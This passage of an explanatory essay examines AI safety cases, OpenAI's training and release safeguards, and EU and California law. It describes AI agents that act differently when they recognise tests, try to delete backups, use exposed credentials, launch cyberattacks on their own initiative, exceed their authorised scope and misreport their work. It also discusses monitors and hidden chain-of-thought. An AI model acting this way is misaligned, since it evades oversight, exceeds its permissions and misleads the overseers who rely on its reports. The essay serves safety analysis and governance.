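A good reviewer looks for doubts that would defeat the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. One is that the agent might recognise simulated tasks and behave differently in real ones. If it tried to delete the backups on every real task, the expected number of permanent losses would be $12{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.2$ a year, and the claim would fail badly. More simulated tasks of the same kind wouldn't remove this doubt. The developer would do better to strengthen the other two parts of the argument, which depend less on the agent's behaviour.

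But multiplying the limits for those parts assumes that the permissions and the second copy fail independently. If one administrator's password gives access to both, an agent that finds it can get past both. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found and used exposed credentials, so this is plausible. The developer could respond by having staff unplug the second copy after each update, since a password can't give an agent access to a disconnected disk. Her reviewer might then ask what happens if the agent damages the files before anyone copies them.

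Eventually the developer must either answer every serious doubt or narrow the claim, gather more evidence or keep the agent away from the backups. She can never rule out a doubt that nobody has thought of but, unlike with a bare assurance, the company can see which assumptions its data depends on. When she updates the model, the company also knows that the first row of the table needs new evidence, while the third may not.

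### What OpenAI asks for before training and release

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which the training program rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because every new level of capability brings new complexity.

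The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several proposed safeguards. Developers should measure whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which a run can't go ahead. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should keep unalterable records of agents' actions, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run before it does harm. According to Mowshowitz's outline, the guidelines also call for written dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

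These precautions are sensible, and several address specific failures in the Hugging Face incident. But a company could take them all and still lack what a safety case requires, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The written dissents come closest to what a safety case needs, since they require someone to look for defeaters. Mowshowitz would welcome the full list but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. The backup example supports this proposal, because every blocked attempt is evidence about how often the agent tries to misbehave.

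The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage. OpenAI makes release decisions under its *Preparedness Framework*, which is concerned with severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it anyway because it believed that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*).

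That judgement depends mostly on the word "sufficiently", which has no numerical threshold. Two people could agree on every test result in the system card and still disagree about whether OpenAI should have released the model. Later evidence could also change their minds. Less than a month after the release, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative far more often than its predecessors, according to Axadle.

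Tests had found definite faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which made the decision not to release it easier. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was better than earlier ones in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work accurately. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes her as saying that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. OpenAI shelved only the release, and hoped to train the same base model further for use in later versions of GPT-6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

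A failed test can stop a release without anyone having to explain or predict the model's behaviour in detail. A pass by the next version is harder to interpret, because further training might have made that version more honest, or it might have removed only the kinds of dishonesty that the tests detect.

A safety case also depends on the people who write it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, resigned in the autumn. In his resignation essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the deeper problem is their culture rather than particular rules or laws. Mowshowitz sees no hope for rules or laws without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get around a rule will manage it. An outside reviewer has less reason to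 get around the rules, but she can help only if she sees the same evidence as insiders.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. They also need an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Developers have to reduce the risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. These requirements are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

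The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could therefore comply with a short, true account that leaves out most of the computation. The Act doesn't require a complete account, so the lender would not be in breach even if Yampolskiy is right that no such account can be complete.

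The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet these duties and those under California law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, where the concern is that they might get around human oversight.

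California's law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that companies can design their own ways of managing risk but must disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The report says that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Outside audits could help with both, but confirming that a company followed its own procedures doesn't show that the procedures were good enough.

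None of these laws requires a fully accurate explanation, a forecast of specific actions or a proof of safety. They require forecasts only loosely, in that developers must identify the kinds of harm their systems might cause. The terms "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk leave regulators to decide how much doubt to tolerate, just as "sufficiently" leaves OpenAI to decide.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models were about to pass a set level. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Yampolskiy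 has a similar worry, but he doubts that any safeguard could be adequate, while they would raise the limits as confidence in the safeguards grew.

The proposal needs a way to tell when a model is about to pass a level. OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next fragment a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would first need enough access to measure the models independently.
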